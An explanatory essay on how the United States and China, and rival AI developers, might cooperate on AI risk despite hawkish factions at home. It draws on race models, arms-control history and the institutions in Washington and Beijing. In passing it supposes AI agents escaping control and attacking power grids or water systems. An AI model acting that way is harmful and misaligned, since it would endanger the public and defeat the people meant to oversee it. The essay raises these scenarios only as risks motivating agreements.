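# How rival states and AI developers cooperate on AI risk when factions at home oppose it

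## Why rivals might agree on AI risk, and how politics at home enters

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for AI incidents. The two countries were still competing. Trump had declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread American belief that a race with China has already begun. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with over 53 billion dollars in investments. Rendall and colleagues nonetheless judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

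To cooperate on AI risk, each rival must believe that the other will keep the agreement, and each leader must have enough support at home to make the agreement and keep it. That support depends partly on factions, which are groups inside a government, legislature or company that have their own aims and some power to help or hinder an agreement. Hawks give priority to being stronger than the rival and doubt that it will keep its word. Doves give more weight to the costs and dangers of competition and are more willing to accept mutual limits. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, face similar problems with one another and with their own investors, boards and staff.

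### What rivals could agree on

The closest precedent is arms control. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* uses Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Because this definition is based on purpose, it covers much more than treaties that cut missile numbers. It includes agreements that limit where armies may place their weapons or how they may use them, and agreements that only reduce the danger of accidental war or surprise attack. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, so they are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

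AI rivals have a similar range of options. The lightest commitment is to use an incident channel to warn the other side of a serious AI accident or attack. A limit on use would let each side build a system but not use it for certain tasks, such as deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances on that point, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep them, especially a weaker one that was losing ground. Shared tests would let both sides measure dangerous abilities the same way. Limits on development go furthest, up to a moratorium on superintelligence. Some of these measures fall outside the 1961 definition, since a company can lose control of a model without any army involved, but a warning about such an accident serves the same purpose as the older measures against accidental war.

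Hawks and doves can support the same text for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims, each based on a different view of why wars happen. People who blame the arms industry and its allies want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward a first strike want stability, and would limit those weapons while permitting defensive ones. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning limits that hold the dangerous state back more than their own. The Nixon administration's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 served all three aims. An American hawk might accept a cap on AI development because it froze an American lead, while a dove welcomed the same cap as a first step. But terms that attract hawks in one country by preserving its lead will tend to repel hawks in the other.

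### When mutual restraint is stable

Whether rivals can hold to a limit depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control over the system, or conflict between great powers.

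Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25 as an illustration. Two countries that both hold back can each expect half of 10 plus half of 2, or 6. A country that races alone expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, less the cost c. The country it leaves behind expects 4 less c, and two racers expect 6 less c each. With a small shared cost, c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, Country 1's first:

| c = 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
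|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the other country holds back, a country gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back too. If the other races, it gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Each does better by racing in either case, so both race and get 5, although both could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a promise of restraint does little to change the outcome, because each side gains by breaking it even if it trusts the other to keep its word.

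With a larger shared cost, c = 4, the ranking changes:

| c = 4 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a country now gets 6 by holding back too and 4 by racing. Mutual restraint has therefore become a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since a country whose rival races gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for smaller game if they doubt their partner. The game changes at the point where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from racing alone, which is 2 with these numbers.

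With the same numbers, a country in the stag hunt does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 2/c. That threshold is 50 per cent at c = 4 and 20 per cent at c = 10. At c = 1 it is over 100 per cent, so no degree of confidence is enough.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, countries can sustain restraint if they face the choice repeatedly. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the two countries choose whether to race in every round until AGI arrives, earning returns in the meantime. Each can threaten to race permanently once the other has raced. This threat works well if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if mutual restraint earns more than mutual racing before AGI arrives. The threat becomes less effective as AGI gets closer, because AGI's arrival ends the game and leaves no later round for punishment.

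### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate around common knowledge of the risks. Several other papers argue that the stag hunt already better describes competition over superintelligence.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions usually used to justify a race to superintelligence also give states reason to avoid one. Those assumptions are that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. But a technology that could overpower a nuclear-armed state would give rivals a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. It would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and give whoever ran it enormous power at home. A state that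 weighs these dangers prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

Katzke and Futerman's example shows how much the decision then depends on expectations. Suppose US officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they will build. Evidence that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. The argument is less persuasive to an official who expects a lead in AI to bring large but ordinary advantages, because Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage without trying to prove it.

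In a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model states that either pause or race. A racer that wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. They first consider two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, only a race is stable. From about 1.6 to 8.9 times, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the stag hunt. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races. Doubling their measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

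*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post of August 2026, reaches a similar turning point by a simpler method. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, racing against a rival who holds back stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. The post also quotes an opposing view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that any arms-control balance would be extremely unstable, because breaking out would be easy and a delay of months could leave a country behind for good. In the post's arithmetic, the turning point does not depend on how bad it is to lose. That seems right, but the worse a defeat would be, the more confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Aschenbrenner's objection therefore still holds as a point about trust and verification.

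In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the single choice with a continuous one, in which two firms set their speed of development, between 0 and 1, at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both firms start at the threshold, they may earn more by keeping pace with it forever than by racing forever. They do so if the effective hazard, a single rate that summarizes the risk of racing, exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is the profit growth they give up by slowing down.

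Rivals may keep racing even when both would benefit from slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly concludes that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

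The models share largely the same mechanism. Its main input is how bad leaders think a loss of control would be compared with victory, which the models cannot determine. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this: AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that dismisses the danger will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk.

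### The game at home

These models also treat each country or firm as a single player. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. They note that an American governing party is also trying to stay in power in a four-year election cycle, which can favour decisions that go against the country's long-term interest.

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this problem in 1988, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. In his two-level game, a leader must satisfy a foreign counterpart and people at home at the same time. Each side's win-set is the set of deals that its people at home would accept, and an agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

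Suppose two governments are negotiating how much one of them will cut the compute it uses for its largest AI training runs. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. On a scale from 0 to 10, the rival demands a cut of at least 4. At home, the legislator with the deciding vote will accept a cut of up to 6, and a hawkish faction will accept up to 3.

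| What the faction can do | Home accepts | Rival accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 0 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
| Veto | 0 to 3 | 4 to 10 | None |

If the faction can only vote, it loses, and the leader can sign anything from 4 to 6. If it holds a veto point, a step in the process such as a budget where opponents can block an agreement or cut off its funding, no deal is possible. Everyone's opinions are the same in both rows. A leader in the lower row might still try to win the faction over with a side payment, such as spending on weapons the agreement doesn't restrict, if the cost is bearable. The rival's minimum of 4 likewise reflects what factions in its own capital will accept.

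Opposition at home can also help a negotiator. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede more may get better terms, because the other side must accept them or have no deal. If the deciding legislator will accept a cut of only 4.5 instead of 6, and the negotiators split the available range down the middle, the agreed cut falls from 5 to 4.25. If the legislator's limit drops below 4, the least the other side will accept, no deal is possible. Leaders therefore benefit from hawks who are strong enough to limit concessions but too weak to prevent an agreement, and they have a motive to exaggerate how strong their hawks are.

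Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, objects that Putnam's framework merges different kinds of domestic influence and neglects third parties such as military allies. He distinguishes contacts between officials of different governments, links between private groups across borders, and "cross-level" contacts between a government and domestic actors in another country. His case is the US-Soviet negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s. Protesters in Western Europe pressed their own governments, which in turn pressed Washington, but Knopf argues that the protests also directly strengthened certain positions in the Reagan administration's internal debates. A number line with fixed limits cannot show this, because foreign influence moves the limits and helps decide what the two sides negotiate about. Chinese officials would be exerting a similar influence if they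 offered a concession to strengthen American doves.

### Treaties, executive agreements and working understandings

The form of an agreement partly determines which veto points matter. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can defeat it when all 100 vote. The president can conclude an executive agreement without that vote. It can still bind the country under international law, although Congress may have to fund it or pass legislation to carry it out. A working understanding is a shared practice or political commitment with no legal force, so it needs no ratification and a later leader can legally abandon it. In the table above, choosing a lighter form can move a hawkish faction from the lower row to the upper one.

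A working understanding may be quite detailed even if it isn't legally binding. Vaynman counts any agreement with written rules as formal, including political ones. States that already expect each other to hold back may prefer to write nothing down, since monitoring has drawbacks.

Rival AI companies resemble rival states in the ways the models capture. Each company fears that if it slows down, a competitor will press ahead, and a chief executive who favours restraint needs the support of investors and researchers who could leave for another company. But companies operate under governments, which can require them to disclose tests, enforce their contracts or use competition law to stop them from coordinating. No authority has similar power over the United States and China. Companies and states may also have different motives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its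 future profits, and they note that firms would find it easier to sustain restraint if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

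## Who opposes AI agreements in Washington and Beijing, and where they can stop them

American politicians do not divide neatly by party over an AI agreement with China. In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss how to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Semafor asked three senators about the plan. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported it because he thought the two leading AI countries needed some agreed limits. Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey and a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, was the most hawkish of the three. He doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

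Some hawks object to talking with China more than to talking about AI risk. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, held a panel at the Capitol on the dangers of AI, and the speakers included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders' concerns but thought them overstated, and that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus. In his view, China was keeping control of its own AI assets while Sanders offered it a say in how America handles the same technology.

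Organised support for an agreement has come from Democrats. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) records that 29 House Democrats asked the administration on 18 September 2026 for shared safety standards and red lines, a standing crisis channel, steps against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contacts between American and Chinese researchers. Five days later, 17 Democratic senators went further, asking for a formal agreement with means of checking compliance and urging Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*. In November, two days after the midterm elections, the Virginia Democrat James Walkinshaw called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue, according to DiMolfetta and Robles's *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed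 with China on AI* (2026).

Fear of AI itself is more evenly spread. At a House roundtable in April, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). But a legislator who fears AI may still want America to lead in it. At a Senate hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead, according to Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026). The same politician can also be a dove on one measure and a hawk on another. While his colleagues were asking for an agreement, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

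### Three objections to an agreement

Blumenthal's distrust is a more serious objection to a cap on AI training than to an incident channel. If China could gain a lead by secretly breaking a cap, it would be dangerous for the United States to promise to respect the cap without a good way of checking that China did too. The 17 senators accept this, and cite the US-Soviet nuclear agreements as proof that adversaries can build checks into a bargain. An incident channel needs much less trust. Walkinshaw argued that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do. If Beijing hid an accident anyway, the United States would be roughly where it is now, as long as its officials had not become less vigilant because the channel existed.

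The fear that talks will leak secrets has some basis too. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies on both sides, cites American worries about Chinese theft of intellectual property and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it, and in Washington that sounds like a request for American technology. According to Semafor, the developer Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

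Former officials have replied, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), that the talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is only partly persuasive, because Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States. A better reply is to choose subjects that require little disclosure. A government can report that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking a power grid without handing over the model. The Asia Society study suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject to make progress on early, because neither government wants such abilities to reach third parties. It describes cyber operations as more sensitive because of recent Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure.

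The third objection is that talks would slow only America. Opponents often support it with arguments against domestic limits. Sanders had also proposed a moratorium on new American data centres, which Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called "idiocy" that would help China. Warner's criticism applies to a limit that binds only one country. Talks alone would slow neither country, and a mutual limit would slow both if both kept it. The hawks have a stronger point about timing. The 17 senators want Congress to keep strengthening domestic safeguards while the two governments negotiate, so American developers could face new rules years before Chinese developers faced any under an agreement.

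Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that even if a country gains speed by dropping its safeguards, it will not keep the lead for long. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and so need not slow them much. But the narrowing gap can also support the hawks' argument. If a rival is only months behind, America could lose its lead by pausing for a few months, and a hawk who expects the first superintelligence to be decisive will care more about those months than about how long the lead lasts afterwards.

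### Whether companies sold Washington the race

Several companies have used the idea of a race with China to ask for things they wanted anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised over 100 million dollars, partly to oppose policies that "enable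 China to gain global AI superiority".

In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. The claim about China may have had no basis, and one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

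These cases show that companies promoted the argument and stood to gain from it, but not that they invented it or that it is false. American alarm began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer accepts that some advocates have sincere and legitimate concerns. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both positions suit the companies' interests or beliefs, and at least one must be a poor guide to policy. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, financed think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's controls, which connects the publication to one side of this dispute.

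The argument still makes cooperation harder, because people in both countries hear it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant told her group that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes how American hawks could unintentionally weaken Chinese doves.

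Believing that the United States is in an AI race with China need not rule out talks. Shortly before Bessent took charge of the dialogue, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. A hawk with this view may still talk to China about keeping models from terrorists, since such an agreement would not reduce the American lead.

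### How the military and bureaucracy impede agreements

Opponents inside a government have often done more than legislators to limit arms control. *Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984) examines 25 years of American negotiations with the Soviet Union and concludes that obstacles at home regularly defeated agreements that were possible in substance. Satellites had by then made compliance easier to check, and Soviet negotiators had proved tough but serious, yet the results were modest. Between 1971 and 1980, the decade of the strategic arms talks, the number of deployed nuclear warheads doubled on the American side and tripled on the Soviet side.

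Miller argues that much of the difficulty in arms control arises before negotiators meet the other side. The White House, the State Department, the arms control agency and the many parts of the Pentagon must first agree on what to propose, and each tries to protect its own interests. Few Pentagon offices gain from limits on weapons, because their job is to provide security by acquiring them. William Hyland, who took part in the process for years, wrote that arms control creates an environment for "bureaucratic guerilla warfare against military programs". President Carter recalled that the SALT II treaty took as much negotiation in the United States as with the Soviet Union.

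The military can shape a treaty before it reaches the Senate partly because it can influence the Senate's vote. Presidents believe that senators will not approve a treaty that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, oppose, so they drop whatever the chiefs will not accept. President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not persuade the chiefs to agree, so he settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which still allowed underground testing. The Senate's veto can therefore shape an agreement without being used. The chiefs can then support the finished treaty in public because the president has already dropped the terms they opposed.

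Officials who lose the internal argument can still take their case to Congress or the press, look for ways around the restrictions, or ask for concessions in return for their support. All this takes time, and the technology can change in the meantime. SALT II took seven years, from 1972 to 1979, and some of its hardest questions concerned weapons, such as cruise missiles, that negotiators were not considering when the talks began. AI models change much faster than missiles did, so an agreement that defined dangerous systems by their technical features could be out of date before agencies had approved it.

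Elections shorten the time further. Miller estimates that a new administration loses about a year reviewing its predecessor's policy, and that the year before a presidential election may be lost as well. If the same holds for AI, talks that began in 2026 have until about the end of 2027. The pattern has exceptions. Miller notes that President Nixon found the first SALT agreement useful to his 1972 campaign. A president facing voters worried about AI might see a deal with China the same way.

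Miller also concludes, too strongly, that any agreement that survives all these obstacles must be modest. Three years after he wrote, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But that treaty fits his argument that a determined president can override much of the opposition. The parallel with AI is also limited, because private companies, not the armed forces, build the leading models. The Pentagon may therefore have less to lose from some AI agreements than it had from missile limits, and companies may have more to lose.

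Leaders cannot count on public opinion to support an agreement. In Miller's account, Americans feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and supported arms control in general while doubting particular treaties. In a 1979 poll by the Committee on the Present Danger, a group campaigning against SALT II, only 20 per cent of respondents supported the treaty, and 71 per cent of those with an opinion opposed it or wanted more protection for American interests first. The poll may be biased because the committee had an interest in the result, and the 71 per cent includes both people who wanted changes and people who wanted no treaty. A poll on AI would have the same problem if it asked about "an agreement with China" without saying what each side would give up.

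### Where opponents in Washington can block an agreement

The Senate's two-thirds vote is the highest barrier, but it applies only if the president chooses a treaty. The 17 senators who asked for a formal agreement are about a quarter of the 67 a treaty would need if all 100 senators voted. Some Republicans would probably vote for a treaty if a Republican president asked them to, but a Democratic president could not count on their votes. The current talks have produced no treaty. An incident channel can operate without one, so its opponents would have to use funding, export rules or the agencies to stop it.

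A budget rider is a condition that Congress attaches to a spending act. The president cannot strike out a single clause, so he must accept the condition or veto the whole act. The Wolf Amendment of 2011 used a rider to restrict cooperation in space. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the budgets of NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The amendment barred both agencies from spending money to plan or carry out bilateral cooperation with China or a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically allowed it. It also barred NASA from spending money to host official Chinese visitors.

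The science office tested the ban within weeks, when its director, John Holdren, took part in talks with Chinese officials in May 2011. Justice Department lawyers defended him, arguing that Congress could not stop the president from choosing his own agents for diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, disagreed and found that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Neither side could force the other to accept its view, and officials who wanted to talk to China now had to consider whether they were breaking the law.

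Congress has kept the restriction in later spending acts, but NASA can go ahead if it first consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. In 2019 NASA was able to exchange data with China about a landing on the far side of the Moon. But the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to cooperate, and some officials applied the rule too widely. In 2013 a NASA centre turned Chinese scientists away from an astronomy conference, and Wolf himself objected that his clause covered only bilateral dealings.

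Opponents of AI talks could copy this tactic. The rider already covers the White House science office, whose director, Michael Kratsios, the Asia Society study names as a possible participant in the dialogue. The same annual spending act funds the Commerce Department, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Congress could add CAISI to the rider, which would keep the government's main testing experts out of bilateral talks but leave diplomats free to attend. The constitutional argument that Holdren's defenders used would be weaker for a testing body than for the president's own envoys.

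Export-control law can obstruct an agreement in two ways. First, it can prevent the exchanges that an agreement calls for, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national may count as an export even inside the United States. Conversations about published test methods would usually fall outside this rule, but a joint examination of an unreleased model might not. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's more capable research bodies, is also on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named on it. According to the Asia Society study, this would make the academy's participation awkward. Second, Congress can use export-control law to limit what the president can offer. The executive branch can now loosen many chip controls on its own authority, so a president could trade chips for Chinese restraint. If Congress wrote those controls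 into law, as some hawks would like, the president would need its consent to loosen them.

Opponents can also act through appointments. A senator can delay a nomination by refusing to allow a quick vote. In the most relevant case of 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI in April, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. The dispute was about the company and had little to do with China, but CAISI, which would supply experts for any technical talks, lost its leader. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order on advanced models.

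Even without organised opposition, agencies may fail to carry out what a leader has agreed. The Asia Society study calls the main problem an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI understands advanced models but cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency and other security bodies have more power but less experience testing general-purpose models. The Energy Department has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, but those are a small part of AI risk. Treasury leads the dialogue with a small staff and has not traditionally had a major role in AI. A president could therefore agree with Xi on a danger threshold and find that no American agency had the authority to apply it.

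The study also uses this gap to explain why earlier talks, held in Geneva in 2024, did not continue. It says the main reason was that generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, without agencies that had technical capacity and authority over models. That is plausible, but hard to separate from the effect of the change of president in January 2025, which by Miller's rule would have interrupted the talks whoever ran them. Permanent staff could at least have kept up working contacts. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, likewise argues that the two governments should be used to talking before an emergency.

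### What is known about divisions in Beijing

China has no equivalent of the Senate vote, but several powerful bodies share responsibility for AI. The Asia Society study describes their main roles:

| Body | Responsibility for AI |
|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in international talks |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls and trade measures |
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, data security and clearance of generative AI services |
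| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, data centres and investment |
| Science ministry | Research funding and innovation policy |
| Public security and state security ministries | Cybercrime, protection of infrastructure, intelligence |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses, through a separate channel |

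The foreign ministry is the weakest of these relative to its public role. It lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the others, and relies on outside experts such as Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. The commerce ministry has more direct tools, but the National Development and Reform Commission can step in when a case involves strategic technology. So a Chinese negotiator may agree to something that the security ministries or the army then decline to carry out. This matters a great deal for an incident channel, because the security ministries and the army would probably hold the information that China had promised to share.

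Different parts of the system also report to different leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration, so warnings from security officials are likely to reach the top quickly. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, oversees economic planning and technology programmes. The Asia Society paper suggests that Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios instead of putting AI under one chain of command. If so, an official who wants an agreement needs Xi's own support, much as American arms control depended on the president's.

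Chinese scientists are the most visible supporters of cooperation. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua, have signed statements with Western colleagues on limits that AI should not cross. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has called for mandatory safety rules. None of them has authority to negotiate. Their organisations work together through a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association. Unlike CAISI, it is not a government agency and does not test models itself. The Asia Society study adds that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not seriously engaged with this community.

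It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies oppose AI agreements. In July 2026 a bipartisan delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first such visit to China in seven years. Several leading technology companies declined to meet it, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). Analysts took this as a sign that Beijing had become more selective about AI diplomacy, but the companies also had their own reasons to stay away. The commission's reports inform American legislation, and the United States was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models at the time of the visit. The companies' refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a safety agreement.

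Almost all of this evidence concerns responsibilities and public statements. It shows which bodies could obstruct an agreement, but not which of them want to. A ministry responsible for stopping cyberattacks might oppose sharing information with Americans, or it might want early warning of a rogue AI agent more than anyone else in Beijing does. Miller had the same problem with the Soviet Union, and limited his study to American politics because so little was known about Soviet politics. One of his few clues was a private Soviet claim that Leonid Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to win approval for an arms accord in 1974 and so could not easily abandon it. The claim may have been true, but the Soviets also had a motive to make it, because American negotiators wanted Brezhnev to concede more.

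## What it costs a leader to win hawks over

American presidents have often won votes for arms-control treaties by promising more money for weapons that the treaties didn't limit. How much they had to promise depended partly on their reputations. After Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, visited Beijing in 1972, "only Nixon could go to China" became a saying for the idea that a hawk can make peace with a rival more easily than a dove can. Mao Zedong seems to have agreed. According to *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025), he told Nixon that "those on the right can do what those on the left talk about".

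Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that dovish presidents can get agreements through the Senate too, but must offer more side payments than hawkish ones. The extra amount is the ratification premium. They write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could have gone to China as well, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

### Why a hawk's signature reassures the Senate

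Their model has four participants. A president negotiates a treaty with a rival. A deciding legislator casts the vote that settles whether it passes, which in the US Senate is the last vote needed for a two-thirds majority. An endorser is a legislator who specialises in defence. The rival will either comply with the treaty or cheat, and the president and the endorser know which, but the deciding legislator does not. The president signs, the endorser supports the treaty or stays silent, and then the deciding legislator votes.

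Everyone in the home country judges the result by the same formula:

(1 − m_D) + g·m_D/(m_D + m_F)

Here m_D is the share of its resources that the home country spends on its military, and m_F is the rival's share. The first term, 1 − m_D, is what remains for everything else. The fraction is the home country's part of the two sides' combined military effort, and it stands for how much the country gets of whatever they are competing over. Hawkishness, g, is the weight a person puts on doing well against the rival.

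Suppose, with illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, that both countries spend 0.25 on their militaries and a treaty would cut both to 0.16. If the rival cheats and stays at 0.25, the treaty is worth 0.84 + 0.16/0.41, or 1.230, to a legislator with g = 1, which is less than the 1.250 of having no treaty.

| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
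| **Dove (g = 0.64)** | 1.070 | 1.160 | 1.090 |
| **Deciding legislator (g = 1)** | 1.250 | 1.340 | 1.230 |
| **Hawk (g = 1.44)** | 1.470 | 1.560 | 1.402 |

If the rival complies, the dove, the legislator and the hawk all gain 0.09, because the country keeps half of the contested good while spending less on its military. If the rival cheats, the legislator and the hawk lose, but the dove still gains. Against a rival that spends 0.25, the dove would ideally spend 0.15, the legislator would stay at 0.25, and the hawk would go up to 0.35. A dovish president therefore wants to cut military spending whatever the rival does.

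A hawkish president would therefore sign this treaty only if the rival was going to comply, so the legislator can learn from the signature alone that the deal is safe. A dovish president would sign either way, so the legislator would learn nothing from that signature.

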